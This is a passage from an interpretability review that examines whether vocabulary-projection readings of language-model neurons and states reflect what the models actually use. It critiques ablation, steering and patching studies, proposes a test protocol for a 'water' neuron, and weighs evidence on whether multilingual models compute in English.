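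Some models are harder to describe this way than others. Replacing Gemma-4-E2B's unembedding matrix with the reconstructed version left the top token unchanged in only 33% of test states, compared with 90% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The dictionary also depends on language. He et al. trained it separately from the lenses, but they drew half of the training rows with weights based on how often each token ranked highly on English Wikipedia text. The training objective also included a term to preserve the scores of top tokens on that text. Rows for Hindi or Amharic tokens may therefore be reconstructed less accurately than rows for English ones, and a feature that English and Hindi share could be harder to find than one that English and German share.

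We could apply the same decomposition to neurons by taking the dot product of J_ℓw, adjusted for the gain, with each feature direction d_i. A neuron for water might then get one "water" feature instead of a list crowded with English variants. That could reduce the advantage of languages with many tokens per concept. But the autoencoder learns its features from the vocabulary's rows, so it would still have no row from which to learn a concept without a token in any language.

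## Testing whether a reading matches what the model uses

A better lens gives a more sensible list of tokens, but no list can show whether the model uses the direction it describes. To test that, a researcher has to change the direction and see whether the output changes.

### Readable, present and used

A direction is readable if its top tokens suggest a concept. Information is present in a state if some method can recover it from that state. A direction is used if changing it changes what the model writes. These properties often occur together, but not always.

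Ahmad and colleagues found a neuron in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that contributed almost nothing when the model judged whether statements were true or false. Its lowest-ranked tokens are "lie", "lies", "lying" and "Lie", so anyone looking for neurons that help with this task would pick it out. Its contribution to the verdict was −0.10, slightly favoring the wrong answer, on a scale where the whole model scored 7.78. The neuron may still matter for some other task.

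Information can be present in a model's hidden state but unreadable through its vocabulary. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B could write out many words that have no token of their own in its vocabulary, each from a single hidden state.

A model can also depend on content that vocabulary projection barely shows. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models of roughly GPT-2's size and projected what each attention block writes. At every layer, the result was at an angle of 75 to 96 degrees to the model's final logits, so it was almost unrelated to the eventual prediction. Oskin then took the vectors that attention averages across positions and rotated them 10 degrees toward the unembedding directions. This raised the model's error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of an average,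 the ratio fell to 1.05.

Oskin concludes that keeping this content away from the unembedding directions protects the prediction as it forms, while attention mixes information between positions. The result fits that explanation, but it comes from small models and small rotations. At 40 degrees, where random rotations also do serious damage, the ratio fell to 16.

### Function vectors

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming capitals, when a researcher adds it to the model's state. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared how well these vectors work with how easily a lens can find the answer.

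The study covers 12 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, English-to-Spanish translation and spelling words backwards. The models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of X is". To build a vector for a template, Nadaf ran 15 inputs twice, once as bare prompts and once after five worked examples, and compared the average states at the last token:

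v = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

Nadaf then added αv to the last token's state on 50 bare prompts, tried different layers and values of α from 0.5 to 5, and reported the best result. Picking the best setting on the test prompts probably inflates these scores a little.

For comparison, Nadaf applied the logit lens to bare prompts without the vector. A reading counted as correct if the first token of the answer was in the lens's top ten. A task was "steerable" on a model if steering accuracy exceeded 10%, and "decodable" if lens accuracy exceeded 10% at the best layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable and 1 was neither. The stated rule uses average accuracy over templates, but one of the 10 steerable-only combinations has an average steering accuracy of only 8.5%, so the count seems to use the best template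 instead.

Naming capitals on base Llama gave the sharpest contrast:

| Measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 8% |
| Prompt with five worked examples | 84% |
| Function vector, average of eight templates | 66.5% |
| Function vector, best template (added at layer 4) | 88.0% |
| Logit lens on bare prompts, best layer | 5.6% |
| Tuned lens on bare prompts, best layer | 5.6% |
| Logit lens after steering, highest reading | 7.8% |

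Nadaf concludes that the vector steers the model through a part of the state that the unembedding matrix can't read. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the 5.6% figure comes from readings on bare prompts, where the model was right only 8% of the time. There is little reason to expect a lens to find an answer that the model isn't about to give.

The reading after steering is hard to reconcile with the 88%, though it looks like better evidence. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own ranking of next tokens, so if the steered model had named the capital immediately in 88% of cases, the lens would have scored at least 88% there. Unless the readings left out the last layer or used a weaker setting, the mismatch probably comes from the scoring. A lens reading counted as correct only if the answer's first token ranked highly for the next position, while steering counted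 as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. The model may have written something else before the capital, or started it with a different token from the one Nadaf scored, such as a version without the leading space. The 82-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how well hidden the answer was.

The largest gap in the study has a similar weakness. On instruction-tuned Llama, steering made the model name a word's first letter 96% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the lens. But the test counted steering as correct if the letter appeared anywhere in the output, so a model that just repeated the word would apparently pass.

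The vectors' own token lists are more convincing. Vectors that produced past tenses with over 90% accuracy had top tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". Across the six models, correct answers to the task made up only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens on average. One vector serves every country, so it could not contain the answer to a particular question. It could have promoted capitals as a group, but it did not. Nadaf interprets these vectors as carrying an instruction that later layers carry out. That seems right, and we should expect it from a vector that works at layer 4 of 32, since projection leaves out everything the later layers do.

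### Could a stronger readout find the answer?

Nadaf tried two stronger readouts. The first, a tuned lens, left 13 of 14 gaps open (93%). This count includes 14 gaps rather than 10, probably because it treats the sentiment-reversal task differently.

This version of the tuned lens only rescales and shifts each coordinate, whereas Belrose and colleagues' version can also mix coordinates. A failure under the restricted lens seems to be a weaker negative result, because a weaker readout is more likely to miss something that is there. Nadaf argues the opposite, calling the restriction conservative and the failure a stronger negative result. The lens was also trained to reproduce the final state on bare prompts, and on base Llama those final states mostly don't lead to the right capital. The 93% is therefore weak evidence of what a full tuned lens or a Jacobian lens would find in a steered run.

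The second readout was a small two-layer neural network trained to predict the answer from the state. Nadaf tested it on countries and words left out of its training, and used an identical network trained on shuffled answers as a control. A gap counted as closed only if the real network scored at least 10% and beat the control by at least five percentage points. The network closed five of the ten gaps. For capitals on base Llama, it scored 39.6% at Llama's layer 2, compared with 12.5% for the control.

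The tokenizer confounds that result. The network can learn to predict only tokens that were answers in its training data, and a country absent from that data usually has a capital that is absent too. On base Gemma, the network scored 0% for capitals, while the logit lens scored 93%. Gemma's large vocabulary presumably has a separate token for most capitals, so the network had never trained on the tokens it needed. Llama's smaller vocabulary probably splits more capitals into pieces that several of them share, and those pieces may account for most of the 39.6%.

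Three of the five gaps that stayed open involve naming an object's color. The task has only about eight colors, so a top-ten list can hold all of them, and the real and control networks both scored above 80%. These scores can't show whether the model had represented the right color.

The result for naming a word's category (such as "animal" for "dog") is easier to trust because many words share a category. On base Llama, the network scored 44.1%, the control 18.4% and the logit lens 2.3%. The model itself gave the right category on only 4% of bare prompts. The information was apparently present, but the model didn't use it to answer.

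Stronger readouts can therefore close some of these gaps, but a successful reading shows only that the information is present. A more capable readout is more likely to find information that the model does not use.

### Neurons that don't promote a set of tokens

Some neurons have a clear function that no top-token list could describe. One example is the entropy neurons mentioned earlier, which lower a model's confidence through the final normalization. Stolfo and colleagues showed how to screen for them using only the weights. Let V₀ be a matrix whose columns are the directions that the unembedding matrix responds to least (12 out of 768 in GPT-2 Small). For a neuron with output vector w, the share of its length in those directions is

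ρ = |V₀ᵀw| / |w|

A value close to 1 suggests an entropy neuron.

The neurons with the highest ρ also depended most on the normalization. For some entropy neurons, holding r fixed removed most of the effect. In another test, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage followed by an exact copy, which makes its next-token predictions very confident. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during the copy, the model's uncertainty fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had evidently been lowering the model's confidence.

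The same study describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every token's score according to how common the token is. One of them, in Pythia-410M, promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. Its top-token list would probably look like random obscure words, because the pattern is spread over the whole vocabulary.

Other neurons respond to position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Let f_p be how often a neuron fires at position p, and f how often it fires overall. Over T = 2,048 positions, they calculated

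I = (1/T) Σ [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

A neuron that ignores position scores 0, and one that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69. Neurons that scored above 0.05 counted as positional. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons fire in different ranges and together cover every position. Voita and colleagues add that the output vectors of strongly positional neurons don't seem to correspond to meaningful sets of tokens.

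They also found neurons that each fire on one word and its variants. One fires on "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of these neurons have output vectors that point away from the words that trigger them. So a neuron that fires reliably on "water" may well make "water" less likely as the next word.

### Readable neurons that the model does use

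*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a readable list can identify something the model depends on. The paper collects "concept vectors", which Avrahamy and colleagues describe as neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B whose vocabulary projections point to a single concept. When Hong and colleagues ablated these vectors, the models lost knowledge of the concept.

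Hong and colleagues also examined unlearning methods, which are meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. Existing methods hardly changed the concept vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. After unlearning, a vector is still readable and probably still contains its information, but the model mostly stops using it.

Ahmad and colleagues' inert neurons also had readable lists, so a readable list can't replace a test of whether the model uses what the list suggests. The ROTATE channel ablations and Jacobian-lens swaps described earlier are such tests.

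### How the tests can fail

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero, its average value or its value on another text. If the output changes, the model was relying on the neuron. If it doesn't, later layers may have compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect. The final normalization can also compensate, since removing a vector changes r. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that this alone offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, but warns that such averages are hard to calculate.

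Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation is there before anyone intervenes. Some later neurons always push against the signal from the important ones, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. They describe a later neuron's contribution to the verdict as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ measures the strength of the original signal. It is +1 in a normal run and −1 when the important neuron has the activation it would have on a matching statement of the opposite kind. A negative γ means the later neuron opposes the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two others fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). This is good evidence for steady opposition in true-or-false judgments, the main task tested, but other kinds of compensation may exist elsewhere.

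The same scale shows why zero is a risky replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 2, and zero is further from it than either natural value. On the true statement, setting the activation to zero gives λ = −2, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces. On the false statement, it gives λ = +2 and strengthens the correct verdict. In both cases, a change meant to remove the neuron's signal instead produces an exaggerated signal for "false". Replacing the activation with an average avoids this on balance, though not for every pair of statements.

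Steering adds a direction to the state or holds a neuron at a chosen value. It can show that the direction or neuron can produce an effect, but not that the model normally produces the effect that way. The risk of unnatural inputs is greater with steering because researchers often try several strengths and report the one that works best. An effect that appears only at five times the usual strength is weak evidence of how the model processes ordinary text.

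Activation patching copies a value from another run, so the model does produce that value. The combination can still be unnatural, because the rest of the state comes from a different text. The result also depends on which texts are paired. If one mentions water in English and the other mentions oil in Hindi, a change in the output could come from the concept or the language. The choice of pairs is therefore very important in studies of language and script, which rely heavily on patching (discussed in the next section).

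Scoring only one token can make any of these tests unreliable. Ahmad and colleagues measured verdicts using words such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", and dropped any form that a model's tokenizer splits. That is reasonable for English, but in a multilingual test the same rule would drop every answer in a language whose words the tokenizer always splits. Scoring just the first piece would keep the language in the test, but that piece may not identify the answer. For example, प begins many Hindi words besides पानी ("water").

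### A protocol for a "water" neuron

Suppose a neuron's top tokens are "water", "Water" and "waters", and a researcher labels the neuron "water". The numbers in the following illustrative protocol are invented.

The first step is to find out what activates the neuron. The researcher writes 40 sentences about water and 40 matching sentences about another liquid, the same group size as in Avrahamy and colleagues' tests of ROTATE. For example, "The bottle is full of water" is matched with "The bottle is full of oil". Native speakers translate both sets into languages such as Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Amharic. The researcher records the activation at the last piece of the word for the liquid, where the model is most likely to have combined the pieces, and compares the two sets within each language. Without this comparison, the researcher could mistake a neuron that fires on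 all Hindi text for a water neuron.

Two extra sets help separate the concept from the spelling. One describes water without naming it ("She filled the glass from the tap"), and the other uses the word in an unrelated name, such as "Waterloo".

Next, the researcher ablates the neuron on prompts where the next word should be "water". Word order varies, so each language needs its own prompts. A sensible replacement value is the neuron's average activation on similar prompts about oil in the same language. The score is the log probability of the whole word, calculated by scoring its pieces in order, as described earlier. The effect D is this value before ablation minus the value after it. Both values are for the same word, so long words aren't at a disadvantage. Suppose the tokenizer splits पानी into two pieces:

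| | First piece | Second piece, given the first | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| After ablation | 20% | 45% | 9% |

Testing only the first piece would show no effect, even though the ablation halved the probability of the whole word (D = 0.69). The researcher should also calculate D for "oil" on prompts about oil, because a neuron that controls confidence would affect both words.

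The last step is to repeat the ablation on 100 random neurons from the same layer, chosen so that each ablation removes a vector of similar length to the one removed for the water neuron. Matching only the length of the output vectors isn't enough, because a neuron's contribution also depends on its activation, and many random neurons will barely fire on these prompts. If the researcher requires the water neuron to have a larger effect than 95 of the 100 in each language, a neuron with no real effect would pass in at least one of seven languages about 30% of the time, assuming the languages are independent. A claim based on one language therefore needs a stricter cutoff.

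| Result | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| The neuron fires on water in every language, and ablation lowers each word for water more than it does with random neurons, but not the words for oil | Supports "water" |
| Both effects appear only in English | Narrows it to "water in English" |
| It fires in every language, but ablation lowers only the English word | Narrows it to "detects water, promotes the English word" |
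| It fires on "Waterloo" but not on the sentence about the tap | Narrows it to the spelling |
| It fires on water, but ablation makes the word more likely | Refutes "promotes water"; the neuron suppresses the word |
| Ablation lowers the words for water and oil equally | Refutes "water" as a description of the output |
| It doesn't distinguish water from oil in any language, and ablation has no specific effect | Refutes the label |

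If the neuron fires on water but ablating it has no effect, the neuron may not matter, or later layers may be compensating for its loss. To distinguish these, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the later layers' outputs at their original values. An effect that appears only then suggests compensation. If there is still no effect, the neuron probably doesn't matter directly for these prompts, although it could affect other text. Trying several replacement values within the neuron's natural range would also show whether the result depends on the value chosen.

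A missing effect in Amharic might just mean that the model is poor at Amharic. If the model gives पानी or its Amharic counterpart almost no probability before the ablation, the test provides little evidence about the neuron, and the researcher should leave that language out instead of counting it against the label.

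## Whether the tokens show the language a model computes in

Readings of a model's middle layers often contain English words even when the model is reading and writing only Chinese or French. It is tempting to conclude that the model "thinks in English". Step by step, the argument is:

1. When a prompt is not in English, readings of intermediate states show English tokens.
2. The tokens in a reading reflect what the state contains.
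3. So the model does its intermediate work in English.

The observation about tokens holds for many models, but not all. The evidence that these tokens show the language a model computes in is much weaker. A top token is only the best match in the vocabulary, so it can be an English word even when what it represents isn't English. A model also doesn't necessarily use everything its states contain.

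### The original experiment

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed to be the first empirical test of the idea. They used the three sizes of Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese.

Many tokens belong to several languages, so the researchers searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. They found 139, mostly nouns. They then had the model translate a word into Chinese (French "fleur" into 花, "flower"), copy a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last position and compared the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation, such as 花 and "flower". They avoided the tuned lens because it tends to skip ahead to the output, which would hide any English stage.

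In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. "Flower" then rose sharply, and 花 overtook it only near the end. The largest model, with 80 layers, went through three phases when translating:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
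| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and a uniform guess over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have about 15 bits. Token energy measures how closely a state h lines up with the unembedding rows in general:

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens)

The low energy in the middle layers means that much of the state points in directions that have little effect on the logit lens's output. For this reason, Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2's internal common language is a "concept space" that lies closer to English tokens than to others because the model saw so much English in training. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back.

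A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a state has one coordinate for the concept of a flower and one for the language, where positive means English:

| Token | Unembedding row | Score for state (1, 0) | Score for state (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 花 | (0.7, −0.7) | 0.70 | 1.05 |

The state (1, 0) contains no information about language, but "flower" still scores higher than 花 because its row has the larger concept coordinate. 花 scores higher once a later layer shifts the state toward Chinese.

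The experiment tracked only the target word and its English translation, so it could have missed an intermediate stage in a third language. In the copying task, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one, while in French, German and Russian, English still came first. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokenizer caused this difference, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. But the tokenizer can't fully explain it, because the same single-token Chinese words came second to English in the other two tasks.

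### Longer text and other models

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied open-ended writing instead of single words. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit-lens readings. The equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model with the most multilingual training.

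The English equivalents were mostly nouns and verbs. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English, but no English equivalent appeared for "du" or "le". Llama and Aya generally showed no English equivalents for articles, prepositions and conjunctions. This makes it unlikely that the models compose an English sentence and then translate it, since an English sentence needs those kinds of words too.

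As in the earlier study, the researchers looked only for English. Without a count of German equivalents in French text, for example, it is hard to tell from the percentages how special English is. Some matches also prove nothing, because words like "water" are spelled the same in Dutch and English.

Schut and colleagues then tried steering the models with directions for 72 topic words, each built from sentences in one language. They added each direction to the model's state, together with a direction for the desired output language, and checked whether the topic word appeared in the output. Directions built from English sentences worked best, even better than those from sentences in the output language. The researchers take this as evidence that the models select these words in English. But a model trained on far more English than other languages probably represents concepts more cleanly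 when processing English, so English sentences could also give a better estimate of a direction that all the languages share.

Models with other training mixtures often show other languages. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to 54 translation tasks covering 13 languages. They compared Aya-23-8B, which was trained on a balanced mix of 23 languages, with Llama-3.1-8B and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model with further Chinese training and 20,000 extra tokens. In translation from English to Chinese, Llama-3.1's readings were mostly English until the last layers, while Chinese-LLaMA's were mostly Chinese throughout. Aya's showed several languages between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, though English still had the highest probability.

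English was the source language in that example, so some of the English may be the word the model had just read. The Japanese is also ambiguous. Trinley and colleagues suggest that Aya draws on related languages, and their word list minimizes overlap between languages, but Chinese and Japanese share many characters. Across all the tasks, the output language significantly changed the readings for 12 of the 13 languages, while the input language did so for only seven, so the readings seem to depend more on what the model is about to write than on what it has read.

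Other work supports this. Gurgurov and colleagues cite research in which Japanese-trained models alternated between English and Japanese, depending on the target language. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, found English in the middle layers of Mistral-7B but not in those of Qwen1.5, whose training data included a large share of Chinese.

Model size may also affect which language the intermediate layers favor. Lim and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers at these layers, both in the language of the prompt and in English translation. The middle layers of Gemma 2's 2B and 9B versions favored the English answers, while the 27B version favored the prompt's language from layer 22 on. The larger models were also more accurate, so a strong English stage can't be necessary for good multilingual performance. However, the prompts contained the answer choices in the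 original language, so a larger model may just be better at preparing to copy them.

English does seem to help the smaller models. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be higher in languages with more English-like readings. Steering smaller models toward English improved their answers, and steering in the opposite direction clearly made them worse. So the English-like region of the state, whatever it is, isn't just an artifact of the lens.

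### Latin spellings before other scripts

Sometimes the Latin letters in a reading spell a word from the target language instead of an English one. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) calls this latent romanization. When Llama-2-7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, the readings contained pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, before the Devanagari characters appeared.

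To measure how often this happens, they defined a latent fraction for each layer ℓ:

F_ℓ = (1/N) Σ_i (1/T) Σ_t r_ℓ,t,i

Here N is the number of words and T is the number of steps the model takes to write a word. The indicator r is 1 if a romanized piece of word i has a probability above 0.1 at step t, and 0 otherwise. A word that takes four steps and shows a romanized piece at one of them contributes 0.25.

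Saji and colleagues found latent romanization in the last ten layers for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese. In Gemma 2 9B, the fraction for most languages was at most about 0.01 when the model wrote the first piece of a word, and up to 0.2 when it wrote the last piece. They describe romanization as a bridge between concepts and native scripts, but if that were its main role, we might expect it to be most common at the first piece, where the model has to commit to a word. The numbers fit better with a model that has already selected the word and is completing its spelling. Some matches may also be coincidences, because in the middle of a word any substring of the romanized spelling counts, even a single letter.

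Gurgurov and colleagues applied the same measure to transliteration, where the model rewrites a word in another script. With Malayalam as the source, romanized pieces appeared before the model produced Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek, and they were more common than Saji and colleagues had found in translation. This makes sense, since transliteration depends on how a word sounds, and Latin spellings are a common way to write that down.

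Gurgurov and colleagues treat these readings as a sign of what can be decoded from a state, not as causal evidence. To test what determines the script, they took 900 sentences in Hindi and in Arabic, each in native and Latin script, and computed a direction at every layer:

v_ℓ = (average Latin-script state − average native-script state) / (length of that difference)

Adding a multiple of v_ℓ at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B switched the output to Latin script, and subtracting it switched the output to native script. The switch to native script was more reliable and needed a smaller multiple.

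The directions also had different effects in languages the researchers hadn't used to build them. The Latin direction turned Russian, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters. The opposite direction didn't push text toward any single script, and sometimes pushed Polish toward Cyrillic, Indonesian toward Thai script and French toward Arabic script.

They then looked for the attention heads responsible. In Llama-3.1-8B, five heads between layers 20 and 30 (of 32) stood out for Hindi. The researchers copied these heads' outputs from a run in the opposite script and checked which script the model used over the next 60 tokens:

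| Intervention | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the five heads' outputs at the first token only | 36% | 4% |
| Copy them at every token | 100% | 77% |
| Set the top ten heads to zero | 0% | 20% |

Copying five random heads never changed the script, and copying smaller subsets of the five identified heads mostly failed. Heads identified on Arabic also switched Russian between Cyrillic and Latin, so the mechanism isn't specific to one language.

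Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin script is a privileged "substrate" on which the model builds its output. The interventions support the narrower claim that a few late heads push the output toward a non-Latin script, and that the model sometimes writes in Latin script when that push is too weak. This could happen even if the model doesn't first spell every word in Latin letters. Its states might have no particular script until late, and the lens would show Latin pieces because Latin tokens score highest when nothing favors another script.

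### Moving a concept between languages

Patching gives more direct evidence about concepts, because the researcher judges the result by the model's output and doesn't need a lens. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, described by Saji and colleagues, that uses two translation prompts with different concepts, input languages and output languages. One prompt might ask the model to translate the German word for "elephant" into Italian, and the other to translate the French word for "sun" into Hindi. The researcher takes the states at the last token of the German word, from some layer onward, and inserts them at the matching position in the second prompt.

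If the inserted states start early enough, the model writes the Hindi word for "elephant", so the concept has transferred without the German and Italian of its original prompt. If they start too late, the model still writes the Hindi word for "sun", presumably because later positions already contain that concept. Dumas and colleagues concluded that models handle concepts and languages separately.

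Saji and colleagues used the same method to compare scripts. They took states from prompts with Hindi words, written once in Devanagari and once in Latin letters, and inserted them into a Malayalam-to-Italian translation prompt. The probability of the Italian word for the inserted concept was almost identical in the two cases at every layer (KL divergence below 0.01). Once the model has processed the whole word, the script seems to make very little difference to how it represents the concept.

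These results are evidence against a model keeping a separate set of concepts for each language, but they don't rule out an intermediate step in English. If the model internally translated the German word into the English "elephant", that state would be just as easy to move into a Hindi prompt.

Schut and colleagues found a similar separation when they blended states instead of replacing them. They mixed the states from "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch equivalent in various proportions, and did the same with other countries and languages. The models' accuracy stayed between their accuracies in the two languages, while the language of the answer changed, with a bias toward English.

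*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a striking example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), answers 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens shows the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

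So the model uses whatever those directions represent to produce its Chinese answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English here. But the English labels may come from the text used to fit the lens. If that text was mostly English, a direction for a concept of bigness shared by all languages would be labeled "big", and swapping it would change the Chinese answer in the same way.

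In their experiments with language names, they gave the model Spanish passages and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readings in both kinds of task. A language's name in a reading can therefore affect what the model says about the language without controlling which language it writes in.

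### When the model settles on a language

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to find out when a model selects its output language and when it selects the content. They used sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time.

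A successful patch could transfer the content of the sentence, the output language or both. To separate these, Qian and Scherrer also patched in states from a different sentence with the same translation direction. If those states work just as well, the effect can't come from the sentence's content.

When the successful prompt asked for English, the failing run switched to English at layers 15 to 16 of 34. At those layers, states from the wrong sentence worked as well as states from the right one. States from the right sentence began to help more at layer 17. The layer for content was also 17 in a reading-comprehension test, where accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Accuracy stayed near chance with states from the wrong question. When the successful prompt asked for a language in another script, or for a close relative of the failing prompt's target, the switch mostly came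 at layers 22 to 24.

The order was the same in two other models, although in Llama the switch to English was gradual, so its first two stages are harder to separate:

| Model | Layers | English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer then applied the logit lens to the same prompts in Gemma. For translation from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the total probability of Latin-script tokens stayed near 50% up to layer 15, then rose to 56% at layer 16 and 81% at layer 17. For English to Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5% to 10% through layer 23, reached 38% at layer 24 and ended at 97%. The probability of Chinese characters also rose at layer 24. The logit lens and patching results agree well on the layer at which each script appears,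 which is the best evidence so far that the logit lens can be informative about language.

The agreement is weaker for English itself. In the Nynorsk task, English function words had only 1.2% of the probability at layer 16 and peaked at 47% at layer 22, several layers later than the point at which patching could switch the output to English. The task also starts from an English sentence and ends in a Latin-script language, so it is a poor test of whether English appears when neither the source nor the target would explain it.

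Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model defaults to English and only later chooses the requested language. The patching directly shows that a state from a prompt asking for English can make the model write English from layer 16 on, whereas a state from a prompt asking for Russian or Hindi mostly has no such effect until layers 22 to 24. To show that English is the default, one would want to patch in a state from a Russian prompt at, say, layer 18 and get English output. The results for languages other than English are also weaker. Patching produced the new language in 68% to 94% of cases when the target was English or another widely used Latin-script language, but in 44% for Khmer to Chinese and only 8% for Ukrainian to Russian.

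The patches changed a single position, so the layer numbers apply only to that position. The content may well exist in earlier layers at other positions, such as the words of the source sentence.

### Three explanations of the English tokens

English tokens in a reading could mean that the model computes in English, that it computes with shared concepts whose nearest tokens are English, or that the vocabulary or lens produces English regardless of what the model is doing. These explanations can be partly true at once, and to different degrees.

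| Explanation | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model computes in English | English words play a causal role before words in the target language do, and distinctions that English lacks are hard to preserve |
| Shared concepts lie closest to English tokens | Concepts move freely between languages, and training on another language changes which tokens are closest |
| The vocabulary or lens produces the English | Changing the vocabulary or lens changes the language of the tokens, while the model behaves the same |

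The language of the tokens clearly depends partly on the vocabulary and the lens. He and colleagues fitted one Jacobian lens to English text and another to Chinese text, and the two gave "London" and 伦敦 for the same state. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* reports an effect of vocabulary in Qwen, where tokens that hint at how the model is processing a text are often Chinese. The post notes that Chinese tokens carry more information per character, so a short Chinese token may be the best available label for an idea that takes a phrase in English.

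But this can't be the whole explanation. The logit lens isn't fitted on any text, and in the 2024 Llama-2 experiment every Chinese word had its own token. The patching experiment in Gemma also showed that English comes early, without using the vocabulary to read the states. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports preliminary evidence that some of the Chinese tokens in Qwen 3.6 27B, such as a phrase meaning "what does this mean", have a causal role when the model processes ambiguous sentences. So a token's language can depend partly on the vocabulary while the token still reflects something the model uses.

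Telling whether a model computes in English or in concepts shared across languages is harder, because many of the results fit both explanations. English steering directions may work best because the model computes in English, or because they are cleaner estimates of a shared direction. The swap from "big" to "long" and the finding that concepts can move between prompts in different languages also fit both explanations.

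The results that help distinguish computing in English from computing in shared concepts mostly favor shared concepts. A model that worked in English sentences should show English articles and prepositions, but Llama and Aya rarely do. The language of the readings also changes with training, as in Chinese-LLaMA, though that model's vocabulary gained Chinese tokens at the same time. Token energy is low in Llama-2's middle layers, so they could hold a lot of information that no English word expresses.

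That last point suggests a test using translation from Chinese to Japanese. Both languages have separate words for an older brother (哥哥 in Chinese) and a younger brother (弟弟), but English usually calls both "brother". A model that passed along only the English word would confuse the two. If it translates them correctly, it must be carrying more than the word "brother", even if that is the only token at the top of the reading.

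Timing could provide another test. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping an intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the final answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. A researcher could compare "big" with 大 in the same way. If the model first finds the English word and then translates it, swapping the Chinese directions should have no effect in the layers where swapping the English directions works. If the two languages share the concept, both swaps should work in those layers, at least with lenses fitted to both languages.

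For now, shared concepts with an English bias seem the best explanation for models trained mostly on English. Steering results in smaller models show that the bias has real effects, but the evidence doesn't establish that the models are "thinking in English."

### Language-specific neurons

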